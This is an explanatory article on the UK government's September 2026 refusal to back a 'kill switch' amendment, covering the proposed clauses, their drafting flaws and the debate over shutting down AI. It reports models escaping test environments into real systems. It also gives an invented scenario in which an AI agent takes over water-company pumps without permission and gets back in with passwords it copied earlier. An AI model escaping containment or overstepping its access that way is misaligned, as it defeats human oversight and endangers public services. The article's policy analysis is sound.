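# Why the UK government said Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" (September 2026)

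## Background: the Bill, the people and the weeks before the statement

On Friday 11 September 2026 the British government rejected calls for a "last-resort" power to shut down an AI system or a data centre in an emergency. LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack* (2026) quotes the Cabinet Office's statement, which contains the words "cannot simply turn AI off". People often paraphrase them as "switch off AI".

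The press called the power a "kill switch". Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, had proposed it in an amendment to a cyber security Bill then in the House of Lords. A group of MPs had backed a similar amendment in the Commons in May.

### How a model reaches its users

The House of Lords Library defines AI broadly, as the ability of computer systems to do tasks that normally need human intelligence. The argument over the shutdown power was mostly about large general-purpose models, which write text and computer code. The most capable of these at any given time are called frontier models. Developers train a model using software that runs enormous amounts of text and other data through it and gradually adjusts its internal numbers to improve its outputs. Training a frontier model takes many specialised chips weeks or months. The resulting numbers, called weights, are stored in a file,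 and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model without repeating the training.

The developer then loads copies of the weights onto servers in data centres. When someone in Leeds types a question into a chatbot, the question travels over the internet to one of those data centres, where chips use the weights to compute an answer and the servers send it back. The data centre may be in Britain or abroad, and the user usually cannot tell which. A bank or hospital that builds AI into its own software often sends requests the same way, so a British product may depend on a model running in another country.

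"Turning AI off" could therefore mean stopping a training run, locking away the weights, cutting the power to some servers, or blocking the connection between British users and servers elsewhere. Blocking the connection would leave the model running for everyone outside Britain, and cutting the power at one data centre would not affect copies in others. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), published the day before the statement, similarly said that there is no red button, because a company can turn off individual servers but powerful AI systems run across many computers. DW's explanation of the term "kill switch" distinguished several types and levels, depending on what has gone wrong.

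Some developers publish their models' weights. Anyone can download these open-weight models and run them on their own machines, so shutting down the developer's servers would not stop those copies.

AI agents, which use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little or no human direction at each step, add a further complication. An agent asked to fix a fault in a program, for example, opens the files, changes the code, runs the tests and tries again if they fail. The model behind the agent may run in one data centre while the agent acts on computers in another, or on a stranger's computers if it gets into them.

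### What the Bill was for

The Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill updates the Network and Information Systems (NIS) Regulations 2018 and was not originally about AI. The minister opening the Lords second reading debate described the Regulations as the country's only cross-sector cyber legislation, according to Westminster Brief's transcript. The Regulations protect essential services in energy, health, transport, drinking water and digital infrastructure by placing security duties on the organisations that run them. They also cover some digital service providers. Twelve regulators oversee the system.

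The Bill extends regulation to more organisations. Data centres above a set threshold become essential services, on the reasoning that NHS patient records and the financial system now depend on them. It also covers companies that manage large flows of electricity to smart appliances, and large and medium-sized providers of outsourced IT support. Those IT providers are fewer than one in ten of the firms in their industry but earn about 97.6% of its revenue. Regulators could designate a smaller company as a "critical supplier" if its failure could disrupt essential services. The minister's example was the 2024 ransomware attack on Synnovis, a pathology company serving NHS trusts, which delayed 11,000 appointments.

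Organisations would also have to report incidents sooner. Under the 2018 rules, they have to tell their regulator about an incident only once it has caused significant disruption. The Bill requires a first report within 24 hours and a full one within 72, and it extends the duty to intrusions that have not yet done damage. It also raises the maximum penalties and lets regulators recover their full costs from the organisations they oversee.

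The Bill would give the Secretary of State emergency powers to direct regulators and regulated organisations when national security is under threat, for instance by ordering a company to remove an intruder from its network. The minister called these powers "essential last-resort levers" two months before the government rejected a last-resort power over AI. That power would have let the state shut down a data centre, whereas the Bill treats data centres chiefly as something to defend against attackers and keep running.

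The Bill's text largely left out AI. In the same debate, the Earl of Effingham, speaking for the Conservatives, complained that AI was changing how attackers work yet did not appear to feature in the legislation. Peers tried to add it through amendments, and the shutdown power was one of many proposals. UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* lists an amendment from Baroness Kidron and Lord Clement-Jones that would insert "an AI product or service" into the definition of a digital service that the rules cover. According to a legal explainer on Mondaq, Lord Tarassenko sought three amendments on statutory powers for the AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models, and Lord Holmes tabled 48 amendments.

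Peers considered these amendments in a Grand Committee, a committee stage held outside the main chamber, where any member of the Lords may attend and speak. The procedure is the same as in a committee of the whole House, except that no votes may take place. Under the House of Lords' *Companion to the Standing Orders*, the committee can therefore change a Bill only by unanimous agreement, and a single dissenting member can block an amendment, according to a UK Parliament guide. The shutdown amendment could not have passed in Grand Committee over the government's objection, however many peers supported it. A peer who tables an amendment the government opposes can still hope to draw out the minister's reasons, and can bring the idea back at a later stage where the House does vote.

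### Who was responsible

Liz Kendall sponsored the Bill when it entered the Commons on 12 November 2025 (Westminster Brief, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, 2025). The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) prepared the Bill, but the department no longer existed by the time the Lords examined it in detail.

Andy Burnham became Prime Minister on 20 July 2026. The same day, Times Higher Education's *DSIT’s likely abolition criticised by university and tech leaders* (2026) reported that the department was expected to be abolished. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* gave the official account on 22 July. Science and innovation went to a renamed Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, and telecoms and the Government Digital Service went to an enlarged Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport. The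 Cabinet Office, which supports the Prime Minister, took over AI strategy, the use of AI in the public sector, and AISI. A new AI Taskforce, with a prime ministerial adviser on AI, would set the overall direction.

According to Mondaq's explainer, the Bill went to the culture department rather than the Cabinet Office, so one department was steering the legislation while another was responsible for AI safety and issued the September statement. The Institute for Government, a think tank, called the break-up of DSIT a mistake and predicted that splitting its work among three departments with wider briefs would make coordination harder.

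Louise Haigh headed the Cabinet Office as Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster and was also First Secretary of State, according to the Institute for Government's *Six things we learned from Andy Burnham's government formation*. Kanishka Narayan, MP for Vale of Glamorgan since 2024 and a junior minister in DSIT until July, dealt with AI day to day. Government Technology's *No Tech Minister in Burnham's new government* (2026) reported that he became Minister for Artificial Intelligence jointly in the Cabinet Office and the business department, with the right to attend Cabinet. Penketh, head of policy development at BCS, the professional body for IT, gives his rank as Minister of State, which is below that of the ministers who run departments. AI therefore had a minister who could attend Cabinet but no department of its own.

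### From May to September 2026

The Bill had its second reading in the Commons on 6 January and finished its committee stage there on 24 February. Unless another source is named, the parliamentary dates below come from UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025).

- In May the Labour and Co-operative MP Alex Sobel proposed giving ministers a power to shut down data centres and AI systems. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* counted 11 MPs in support, along with ControlAI, a group that campaigns for stricter regulation. The government did not endorse the idea.
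- On 14 May the government reintroduced the Bill in the new parliamentary session.
- On 20 May Narayan, still a junior minister, took a Commons question on the responsible development of AI. The answer, which Westminster Brief reproduces, named AISI, a wider industry of AI assurance, and "robust regulation at the point of use". The MP who had asked then raised warnings that advanced AI could pose existential risks comparable to nuclear or biological threats.
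- In June the US government made Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, turn off its newest ones, and British users lost them without warning, as a law firm's article for the industry group NEPIC recounts.
- On 16 June the Bill completed its Commons stages. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) lists three amendments that went to a vote. MPs rejected one of them, which called for a strategy on reliance on foreign technology, by 255 to 77. The Bill reached the Lords the next day.
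- On 14 July peers held their second reading debate.
- On 22 July, the day the government published its plan for dividing up DSIT, ministers faced an urgent question in the Lords about the department's end, which Saran (2026), in *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans*, reported.
- Over the summer OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that their models had got out of test environments and into real computer systems, in the summary that PBS gives. Lawmakers in Washington responded with a proposed "AI Kill Switch Act".
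- On 25 August the government published a further memorandum justifying the powers that the Bill would hand to ministers. Its own amendments eventually numbered 64, by Mondaq's count.
- On 1 September the Grand Committee began work, and Hale (2026), in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, dates the Lords discussion of the shutdown power to that day. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on the same date without giving AISI access beforehand, the first time it had left the institute out of such testing, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.
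- On 3 September the committee sat again. It did not finish: UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments* (2026), dated 4 September, resumes at Clause 37 of 61.
- By 7 September the amendment had reached the technology press. ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* quoted Clement-Jones calling the new powers a "vital safety net".

Up to this point the shutdown power had been a matter for peers, campaigners and specialist reporters. Then, late on Tuesday 8 September in the United States (already Wednesday in Britain), the researcher Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had worked at both Anthropic and its main competitor, OpenAI, over the previous three years (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Coxon accused the companies of racing towards AI that improves itself and might escape human control, a charge Nolan (2026)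 reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*. He also wrote that those who build AI sincerely think it "could kill us all" before the end of the decade.

Coxon's post had over 115 million views, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, in a listing that AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* put at up to $2 trillion, and warnings about AI's dangers could help the sale by suggesting that the technology is powerful. Coxon told Axios, however, that he left the company two months before any of his equity would have vested and had nothing to gain from a higher valuation. A financial motive for his forecast is therefore hard to find, though this doesn't show that the forecast is right.

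Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (making AI systems pursue the aims people intend) at Anthropic, replied publicly on Wednesday that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He added that he believed Anthropic was trying its best, but that it did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people. Coxon had spoken of the end of the decade, about four years away, and reported what he took his colleagues to believe, while Hubinger looked ten years ahead and gave his own estimate, without a calculation in the post to support it. Still, Hubinger was a senior safety researcher who was staying at the company, and British news reports led with his figure.

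Prime Minister's Questions fell on the same day. LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’* presents Burnham's remarks alongside Hubinger's warning, but Burnham was answering a narrower question from Sir Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, about a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI. Burnham agreed that AI "poses risks to our national security" and said that it could also be a source of solutions. He said Narayan's place at the Cabinet table had "lifted the level of the conversation" about AI within government, and invited MPs of all parties to join in. He did not mention a shutdown power in the exchange as LBC reports it.

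Darren Jones, a former Cabinet Office minister, wrote to Burnham and to the heads of the United Nations and the OECD to ask for a multinational treaty on the development of superintelligence. He argued that governments now had to step in, whether the warnings were sincere or "marketing hype". In response to that day's news, the Cabinet Office defended AISI, which had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release the previous week, and said that the risks "do not stop at national borders".

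Burnham would not face Prime Minister's Questions again for five weeks because of the party conferences (The Spectator Australia, *Andy Burnham resembled an extreme train enthusiast at PMQs*, 2026). The Cabinet Office issued its statement on the shutdown power two days after the session, before the Grand Committee had finished.

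## The shutdown power that MPs and peers proposed

Alex Sobel, the MP for Leeds Central and Headingley, was the first to propose the power, as new clause 12 to the Bill. The campaign group ControlAI worked on it with him, according to its *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*. Eleven MPs added their names. UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) lists seven from Labour, including John McDonnell and Dawn Butler, along with the Conservatives George Freeman and Sir Desmond Swayne, Ben Lake of Plaid Cymru and the independent Iqbal Mohamed.

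Sobel argued for the power on 2 June in Westminster Hall, a second debating chamber where MPs cannot vote. He said most people would be surprised to learn that there is no "big red button" for a dangerous data centre (Parallel Parliament, *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate*, 2026). He wanted ministers to have the power as a last resort against AI-driven cyber attacks and the development of superintelligent AI in British data centres. They could use it when things went wrong, or when there was enough evidence that they would. Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's founder, named the same two threats in a post that Computer Weekly quoted, and argued that Britain is not truly sovereign over AI if it cannot stop such threats on its own soil.

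### What changed in the Lords

Lord Clement-Jones took up the idea after the Bill left the Commons. He proposed a new clause to follow Clause 29, and Baroness Kidron, a crossbencher, and Baroness Harding of Winscombe, a Conservative, added their names to it. LBC says the clause was tabled in September, but it already appears in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), which runs to 26 August, without the star that marks new entries.

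Clement-Jones kept most of Sobel's wording. The main differences are these:

| | Sobel's clause | Clement-Jones's clause |
|---|---|---|
| What ministers could shut down | Data centres, and AI systems "used or deployed by a data centre" | Data centres, and AI systems "deployed on a substantial scale" |
| Which AI could cause an emergency | A system available to many people in the UK or to essential services | Any such system, or one "operating from data centres" |
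| Who had to prepare for a shutdown | Data centre operators | Data centre operators and AI providers |
| Maximum penalty | None stated | Two years in prison, a fine, or both |

Both versions use the same test of scale. They cover an AI system if a substantial number of individuals in the UK can use it, or if its provider makes it available to essential services, so a specialised tool that only a few water companies buy would count. Neither version puts a figure on "substantial". Clement-Jones removed the requirement that a data centre "use or deploy" the system. The phrase was odd, because data centres house the AI systems that companies deploy.

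He also added AI providers, which the Lords text defines as anyone who deploys AI systems on a substantial scale, to those a minister could order to act. Sobel's clause placed duties only on data centre operators, which are often landlords that supply space, power and cooling and may not know what their customers are running. An operator might have to cut off a whole hall of servers to stop one customer's model, whereas an AI provider can withdraw a single model and leave everything else running.

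The Lords version's wider description of which AI could cause an emergency matters for unreleased models. Over the summer, models from OpenAI and Anthropic got out of test environments. An unreleased model that did the same in Britain would have fallen outside Sobel's definition, because its developer had not made it available to the public or to essential services. The Lords version would have covered it if it was operating from a data centre. However, the power over AI systems still covered only those in wide use, so a minister could not have ordered the developer to shut down that model alone and would have had to shut down the data centre.

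Both clauses define an AI system broadly, as a machine-based system that can infer from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions or recommendations. A system that recommends products to a supermarket's customers would qualify. Neither clause sets a minimum level of capability, so the power is limited almost entirely by the definition of an emergency.

### How the Lords version would have worked

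The clause would have allowed ministers to make regulations under Clause 29 that "may" give the Secretary of State the power to direct a shutdown. Even after the Bill became law, that power would not have existed until a minister made the regulations, and ministers could have chosen never to make them.

An invented case shows what would happen if ministers did make them. A software company sells an AI agent that schedules repairs for water companies, and runs it on rented servers in a data centre in Slough. One Monday the agent starts changing pump settings at three of the water companies, none of which has given it access to the pumps. Engineers lock it out, but it gets back in using passwords it copied earlier.

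The data centre operator and the software company would have started preparing long before that Monday. The regulations would have to make both of them install the equipment needed to carry out a shutdown order, provide secure communication channels for the Secretary of State, and hold regular emergency exercises. Failing in any of these duties would be a criminal offence, punishable by a fine, prison or both. The maximum prison term would be two years after a trial on indictment and six months after a summary trial. Ministers would also publish guidance on how planning and licensing authorities could use their own powers to help. A council might, for example, make shutdown equipment a condition of permission for a new data centre.

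Equipment that can shut down a data centre on command would also attract attackers. When MPs debated the Bill on 16 June, several used "kill switch" to mean a threat. According to Hansard, Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, warned that a hostile state could do devastating damage by triggering a kill switch in imported components. She was not talking about Sobel's clause, but the same concern would apply to legally required shutdown equipment, and the demand for secure channels only partly addresses it.

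#### The emergency test

On the Monday itself, the Secretary of State could act only in an "AI security or operational emergency". That means having reasonable grounds to believe three things:

- There is a security or operational compromise of one or more "relevant" network and information systems. In the invented case the evidence would be the water companies' logs and their first incident reports, which the Bill would require within 24 hours.
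- An AI system caused the compromise or contributed to it, and that system was operating from data centres or was in use on a substantial scale. The repair agent meets both descriptions. Much of the evidence would be in the software company's records of what the agent did. The minister would not have to establish whether a human attacker was steering it, because the clause covers AI acting autonomously or otherwise.
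- The compromise poses a "catastrophic risk". Water engineers would have to estimate how many homes could lose their supply, and how soon.

"Catastrophic risk" means a reasonable likelihood of causing or contributing to any of three outcomes: large-scale disruption to critical infrastructure or essential services, significant degradation of the country's security, defence or intelligence capabilities, or severe, large-scale harm to human life. The first doesn't require a risk to anyone's life, so the term is broader than it sounds. The ransomware attack on Synnovis might have qualified if AI had played a part, depending on how a court interpreted "large-scale".

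The standard of proof is also fairly low. The minister needs only reasonable grounds to believe there is a reasonable likelihood of disaster. That is understandable for an emergency power, since waiting for certainty could mean acting too late. But the decision would rest with one politician, because the clause does not require a warrant from a judge, a vote in Parliament, or advice from AISI or any other technical body.

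"Secretary of State" in a British statute ordinarily means any minister who holds that rank. Because the Bill is with the culture department and AISI is in the Cabinet Office, the minister making the decision might not be in charge of the government's AI experts. Another Commons amendment, debated alongside Sobel's, would have helped a little by requiring the national incident response team to pass technical information to AISI within 72 hours of learning about an incident that materially involved machine learning. In the Slough case, that deadline could have fallen on Thursday.

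The first part of the test also makes the power narrower than its supporters suggested, because the minister must have reasonable grounds to believe that a compromise already exists. TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems* reports that Clement-Jones spoke to the BBC of halting a runaway system before it could compromise critical national infrastructure. Sobel wanted ministers to be able to act on evidence that things would go wrong, and both he and Miotti said the power would deal with the development of superintelligence. The clause would allow a shutdown before a catastrophe, but not before a system had been breached or had begun to malfunction. A minister could not use it to stop a company from training a very powerful model if every system in the building was working properly.

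Supporters could reply that an AI escaping its developer's control would probably compromise some system early on, perhaps the data centre's own, and that this would be enough. That is plausible for an AI that breaks out of a test environment. The argument does not cover a danger that ministers can foresee before it has appeared in any system.

#### Giving the order and enforcing it

If the test is met, the Secretary of State chooses what to shut down. In the invented case, an order to the software company would stop the repair agent, while an order to the data centre operator would also stop everything else in the building. The clause does not require the minister to prefer the narrower order or to weigh the harm a shutdown would do. The regulations could add those requirements, and even without them public law would require the minister to act rationally.

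The operator might refuse an order from the minister to shut down the building, because other customers depend on it. The regulations may allow the Secretary of State, or someone the Secretary of State designates, to close the premises, turn systems off or take any other action necessary to control the risk. The clause does not expressly mention entering the building, but officials could hardly close it or turn off its servers by hand without going in. These powers depend on a reasonable belief that someone has committed, is committing or may be about to commit an offence under the clause.

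The only offence in the clause, however, is failing to meet the requirements for data centre operators and AI providers. These cover equipment, secure channels, exercises and restart procedures, but do not expressly include obeying a shutdown order. The list is not exhaustive, so the regulations could add a duty to obey, and ministers would almost certainly want one. Without that duty, an operator that had installed all the equipment and rehearsed every quarter might commit no offence by refusing to shut down.

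After using these enforcement powers, the Secretary of State would have to give the operator written notice of the action and the reasons for it as soon as reasonably practicable, and tell the operator of its right to apply to the High Court. The court could confirm, change or cancel the requirements, add new ones, or order compensation. Both texts require this notice after officials have acted, although Computer Weekly reported that the Commons version would give operators as much notice as possible of a proposed shutdown.

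The clause lets an operator apply to the High Court over the enforcement powers, but not over the original order. An operator that held out until officials turned off its servers could therefore ask the court for compensation, while one that obeyed at once would have to rely on ordinary judicial review, where compensation is much harder to get. This gives operators a small financial reason to resist, and Sobel's text has the same flaw.

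#### Parliament and the restart

Within seven days of giving the order, the Secretary of State must lay a report before Parliament with the reasons for it, and take all reasonable steps to arrange a debate in each House. For the Slough shutdown, the report would be due by the following Monday. MPs and peers could criticise the decision, but the clause gives them no power to reverse it. The clause also doesn't let ministers withhold sensitive details from the report. Baroness Kidron's amendment for a digital sovereignty strategy, on the same list, allows the government to remove information that would prejudice national security. Ministers would probably want the same exception if they had to explain how an AI got into the water supply.

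Before restarting, the operator or provider would have to complete the clause's "post-mortem" processes, which include reporting on the incident and taking measures to stop it happening again. In the invented case, the software company might have to show how its agent obtained the passwords and prove that the agent could no longer reach the pumps. The clause does not specify who would judge this proof. It also sets no time limit on a shutdown, so unless the regulations set one, the data centre could stay shut down until someone in government was satisfied or the High Court intervened.

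Even if ministers never made the regulations, the Secretary of State would also have to report to Parliament every six months on what was causing AI emergencies or might cause them. The report would have to consider hostile uses of AI by states and others, the ability of autonomous systems to carry out cyber attacks, and the development of AI that could escape human oversight, which, according to the text, people describe as "superintelligent AI". ControlAI presents this wording, which is nearly identical in Sobel's version, as possibly the first legal definition of superintelligence. That is generous, because the wording only identifies a subject for the report, and no power or duty to shut anything down depends on it.

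### Gaps in the drafting

Three cross-references in the Lords version point to the wrong subsections. Clement-Jones inserted a new subsection 6, which sets out the penalties, and every later subsection moved down by one. The cross-references in those later subsections still use the numbers from Sobel's version, where they were correct.

- Subsection 8 requires written notice when someone uses the powers in subsection 6. The powers to close premises and turn off systems are now in subsection 7.
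- Subsection 9 lets the High Court rule on an application under subsection 7(b). The right to apply is now in subsection 8(b).
- Subsection 11 tells public authorities to have regard to guidance under subsection 9. The guidance is now in subsection 10.

If the text were read literally, the first two slips would stop the operator's safeguards from applying to the powers they are supposed to control. A court would probably understand what Parliament meant, and the government's lawyers could have corrected the numbers in minutes.

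A change of layout has a larger effect on the literal meaning. In Sobel's version, the words "in the event of an AI security or operational emergency" follow the whole list of things ministers could shut down. In the Lords version, they are part of the second item, AI systems, so on a strict reading a minister could shut down a data centre without any emergency. The explanatory statement beneath the clause makes clear that nobody intended this. The clause also does not define "relevant" network and information systems. Baroness Kidron's amendment on AI "red lines", a few pages earlier, defines them as systems belonging to operators of essential services, critical suppliers and certain digital and IT providers.

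The clause is much less clear about AI systems that are used in Britain but run abroad. If the software company had put its repair agent on servers in Virginia, there would be no British building to shut down. But the agent would still be available to British water companies, which is all that "substantial scale" requires, and the company would still be an AI provider. On that reading, the Secretary of State could order the company to withdraw the agent wherever the servers were.

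The explanatory statement suggests a narrower reading. It refers to an AI system deployed on a substantial scale "in data centers", and the clause takes its definition of "data centre" from the NIS Regulations, which deal with services in the UK. Explanatory statements are not part of the law, so the broader reading is probably the better one. But courts generally presume that a British statute does not govern what a foreign company does abroad unless Parliament has made that plain, and the clause does not address this. It also does not explain how a minister would serve an order on a company with no British office, or how anyone would enforce the two-year sentence against its directors. Sobel told MPs on 16 June that the government can regulate data centres because they are in Britain, and his version stayed closer to that principle. Clement-Jones extended the power to AI providers to cover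 the models that most British people use, but left unsettled whether the law could apply to them. ITPro reported an industry complaint that a kill switch "only solves half the problem" while British firms rely on foreign technology.

### What happened to each version

MPs debated Sobel's clause on 16 June, at the Bill's report stage in the Commons. They took it in one large group with many other amendments, on subjects from food supply to election security. Sobel spoke in the debate. In such a debate, only the leading amendment is formally before the House at the start, and the others come to a vote only if the Chair allows it.

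Sobel's shutdown clause was never put to a vote. Valerie Vaz records votes that day on three other amendments: the strategy on foreign technology, a register of states that threaten British cyber security, and a ban on sharing information with countries that cannot guarantee a fair trial. The government won all three votes, and the most popular amendment lost by 246 votes to 162. Given those results, the shutdown clause would almost certainly have lost too, unless a large group of Labour MPs had rebelled. The Bill then passed its third reading without a vote.

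Kanishka Narayan wrote to MPs on 14 July about questions they had raised in the debate. The UK Parliament's summary of the letter lists the food sector, internet-connected components and the protections in the legislation, but not the shutdown power.

In the Lords, the clause came up on 1 September, the first day of Grand Committee. Clement-Jones called it "a necessary emergency kill switch" and said that the government had no clear statutory power to order an emergency shutdown. Whether that is right depends on how far ministers' other powers reach. Peers could not vote on the clause in Grand Committee, and UK Parliament's third marshalled list shows that by the end of the second sitting they had moved past the place where it would have gone.

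A peer in that position usually withdraws the amendment after the debate so they can table it again at report stage. Clement-Jones had also tabled a less drastic new clause, marked as new or altered on the 26 August list. It would have let AISI set safety standards for certain frontier systems, inspect them, and require a provider to suspend one that fell short. AISI could have used that power where a model's capabilities posed a material risk to essential services, without waiting for a breach.

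Sobel was also planning a separate AI Security Bill for later in September. It would "effectively halt the development of superintelligent AI" in Britain, according to a BBC report cited by TechRadar. The development of superintelligent AI was the part of his original case that the shutdown clause addressed least.

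## What the government said, and what it did not say

The September statement is about a hundred words long. A government spokesperson gave it to reporters on the Friday, and the Press Association's report, which LBC and Nation.Cymru carried, quotes four sentences. Only the first, at 23 words, is about a shutdown. The others are about the responsibilities of AI companies, the work of AISI and the merits of the Bill.

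The spokesperson did not say in those sentences that the government would oppose the amendment. The Press Association described them as "signalling opposition", and the headline shortened that to a rejection. The inference was fair, because a government that planned to accept the amendment would be unlikely to start by saying what Britain could not do.

### The statement, claim by claim

The opening words, that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off", give no reason. Neither Sobel nor Clement-Jones had proposed doing that. Clement-Jones's clause was about a particular data centre or AI system in an emergency. A hospital's scan-reading software would have kept working unless it was part of the emergency or ran in a data centre that was shut down.

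The rest of the sentence gives the statement's only reason against the power. The spokesperson said that if Britain blocked access to a model, people could still develop or misuse it "elsewhere". This is hard to dispute, but the power was meant to protect people in Britain from a catastrophe. A minister who stopped an AI agent in Slough from interfering with British water pumps would have done that, even if someone in another country went on misusing the same model. The argument is much stronger when the agent is running abroad.

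Blocking access also leaves the model running, whereas the clause would have let ministers turn off the machines. Hale, summarising what the Cabinet Office told the BBC, gives a wider version of the argument, in which "shutting down certain infrastructure" would not stop people from developing and hosting the same model elsewhere either. The reference to infrastructure may be the Cabinet Office's or Hale's paraphrase, and it is not in the sentences that LBC quotes. If the spokesperson did mean to include data centres, they were at least responding to the right proposal, though they were still judging a British emergency power by its effects abroad.

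The spokesperson also said that AI companies have "a clear responsibility" to make safe products and to pay for the security that AI needs. That responsibility is neither a reason against the power nor an alternative to it. Water companies are responsible for the security of their networks too, and the Bill would still let ministers give them orders when national security is under threat. The AI companies' responsibility also had little basis in law. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, found that the UK has no legislative framework for the safety and governance of frontier AI.

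The "long-term, science-led approach" that the government promised through AISI is a real alternative for part of the problem. AISI tests models to find dangers early, which should reduce the need for emergency shutdowns. Once an emergency has begun, it can advise but cannot give orders. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee stressed that AISI is not a regulator, and added that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that companies will hand over models before release, disclose incidents, or act when their own safety assessments differ from the public ones.

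Ministers have been more confident about the voluntary arrangement. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* page about national security quotes one telling peers that developers respect AISI and "that is why it has early access". But ten days before the September statement, Anthropic had launched Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving AISI access beforehand. This made it awkward for the spokesperson to offer AISI's work as the government's answer, because the company had just shown that it could leave AISI out. By October, AISI was again receiving major US models before their release, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*.

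Finally, the spokesperson said that the Bill would improve the cyber security of "essential public and digital services", including data centres. Better defences are also a partial alternative to a shutdown power, because they make it harder for a runaway agent to break into, say, a water company's systems. But the clause was an amendment to this same Bill, and peers, who already knew what the Bill would do, were asking whether it did enough.

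Unnamed officials added that the government was exploring whether it needed "further targeted interventions" against the most significant risks, and that any measures would have to be proportionate. They gave no details, so this was at most a possible future alternative to the shutdown power. Their wording suggests they may have thought that power too blunt. The clause would have given that objection some support, because it did not require a minister to shut down a single AI system rather than a whole data centre. But LBC does not report anyone in government making this argument.

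### Three readings of "cannot"

The spokesperson's "cannot" could mean that a shutdown is technically impossible, that the law does not allow it, or that it is not worth doing.

Hale took the government's statement in the technical sense. He summarised it as a warning that domestic kill switches "are no longer feasible", and added that an AI kill switch "may be technically infeasible". The spokesperson gave no technical reason. In that sense, the claim would be true of AI as a whole, since nobody can recall an open-weight model from the machines of everyone who has downloaded it, but false of a single company's hosted model. When the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals in June, the company suspended two models for all users that same evening, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*.

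If the spokesperson instead meant that ministers have no legal power to shut AI down, that is a reason for Parliament to consider creating one, as the amendment proposed. Clement-Jones had told the Lords that the security services and regulators have "no specific agile statutory mechanism" to compel a shutdown. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee later listed the lack of powers to restrict or halt deployment among ten critical gaps in the UK's framework, and recommended ways to address each one.

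A legal obstacle to the amendment itself would have to be one that passing it could not remove. This might be a treaty obligation or the difficulty of enforcing a British order against a foreign company. The committee points out that firms based in the United States and China, beyond the UK's jurisdiction, develop most of the most advanced models. The spokesperson came close to this point with the word "elsewhere", but was talking about what people would do with models abroad and did not mention the reach of British law.

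The best reading of the sentence is that a shutdown is not worth doing. People usually say they "cannot simply" do something when they could do it but expect it to leave the problem unsolved, and the spokesperson immediately named a problem that would remain. But the spokesperson joined the two halves of the sentence with "and" rather than "because", so they may be separate claims. In that case, the spokesperson gave no argument for the first.

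Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, was blunter. Hale quotes him as saying that switching off access to a model in an emergency "will do little to protect you", because superintelligent systems created in the United States would overwhelm Britain anyway. Kokotajlo saw cooperation between companies as a possible way forward. He had in mind an AI powerful enough to defeat a country from outside, and few British powers would help against that. His point applies much less to a weaker agent that has broken into a few networks and is running in a building that ministers can reach.

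### Baroness Lloyd's reply in Grand Committee

Baroness Lloyd of Effra gave the government's fuller reply in Grand Committee in early September, before the statement. She argued that the Bill is technology-neutral and that regulating developers would not stop hostile users.

Technology-neutral legislation places duties on an organisation because of the service it provides, whatever equipment or software it uses. A water company has to protect its network whether the intruder is a person, an ordinary computer virus or an AI agent. The argument matches the government's wider policy on AI. In another Lords exchange, published on Westminster Brief, a minister defended a "context-specific regulatory approach" on the grounds that AI has uses as different as drug discovery and supporting teachers. Rules written for each use leave little room for a general power over models. Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*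 reports that some in government also did not want the Bill to cover too many different subjects.

Technology neutrality is a reason to keep the power out of this particular Bill, but not a reason to deny ministers the power or to oppose a separate AI bill. Supporters could also have redrafted the clause to let ministers shut down any data centre whose systems were causing a catastrophe, without mentioning AI. That would have been as technology-neutral as the rest of the Bill. The government soon departed from the principle itself when it tabled an amendment on AI cyber security incidents on 19 October, as reported in Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

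Baroness Lloyd's point about hostile users is a stronger argument against some of the AI amendments than others. It counts against proposals such as Clement-Jones's other clause, on safety standards set by AISI, because the standards would bind developers and a criminal gang would ignore them. Even there the argument has limited force, because a developer that has to build better safeguards makes its model harder for the gang to misuse.

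The shutdown clause would have worked differently, by taking the model away. A gang that uses a model through a company's servers loses access when the company withdraws it, whether or not the gang obeys British law. But if the gang runs an open-weight model on its own computers, it can keep using the model unless officials find those computers. As an objection to the shutdown power, the argument is therefore right about open-weight models and mostly wrong about hosted ones.

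It also assumes a hostile user. The clause covered AI acting on its own as well, and no criminal was steering the models that got out of their test environments over the summer. The spokesperson's phrase "developed or misused elsewhere" has some of the same emphasis, because misuse requires a person and only "developed" could cover a model that is dangerous on its own. Hubinger and Coxon had spent that week warning about such models.

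### The answer to Sobel's superintelligence bill

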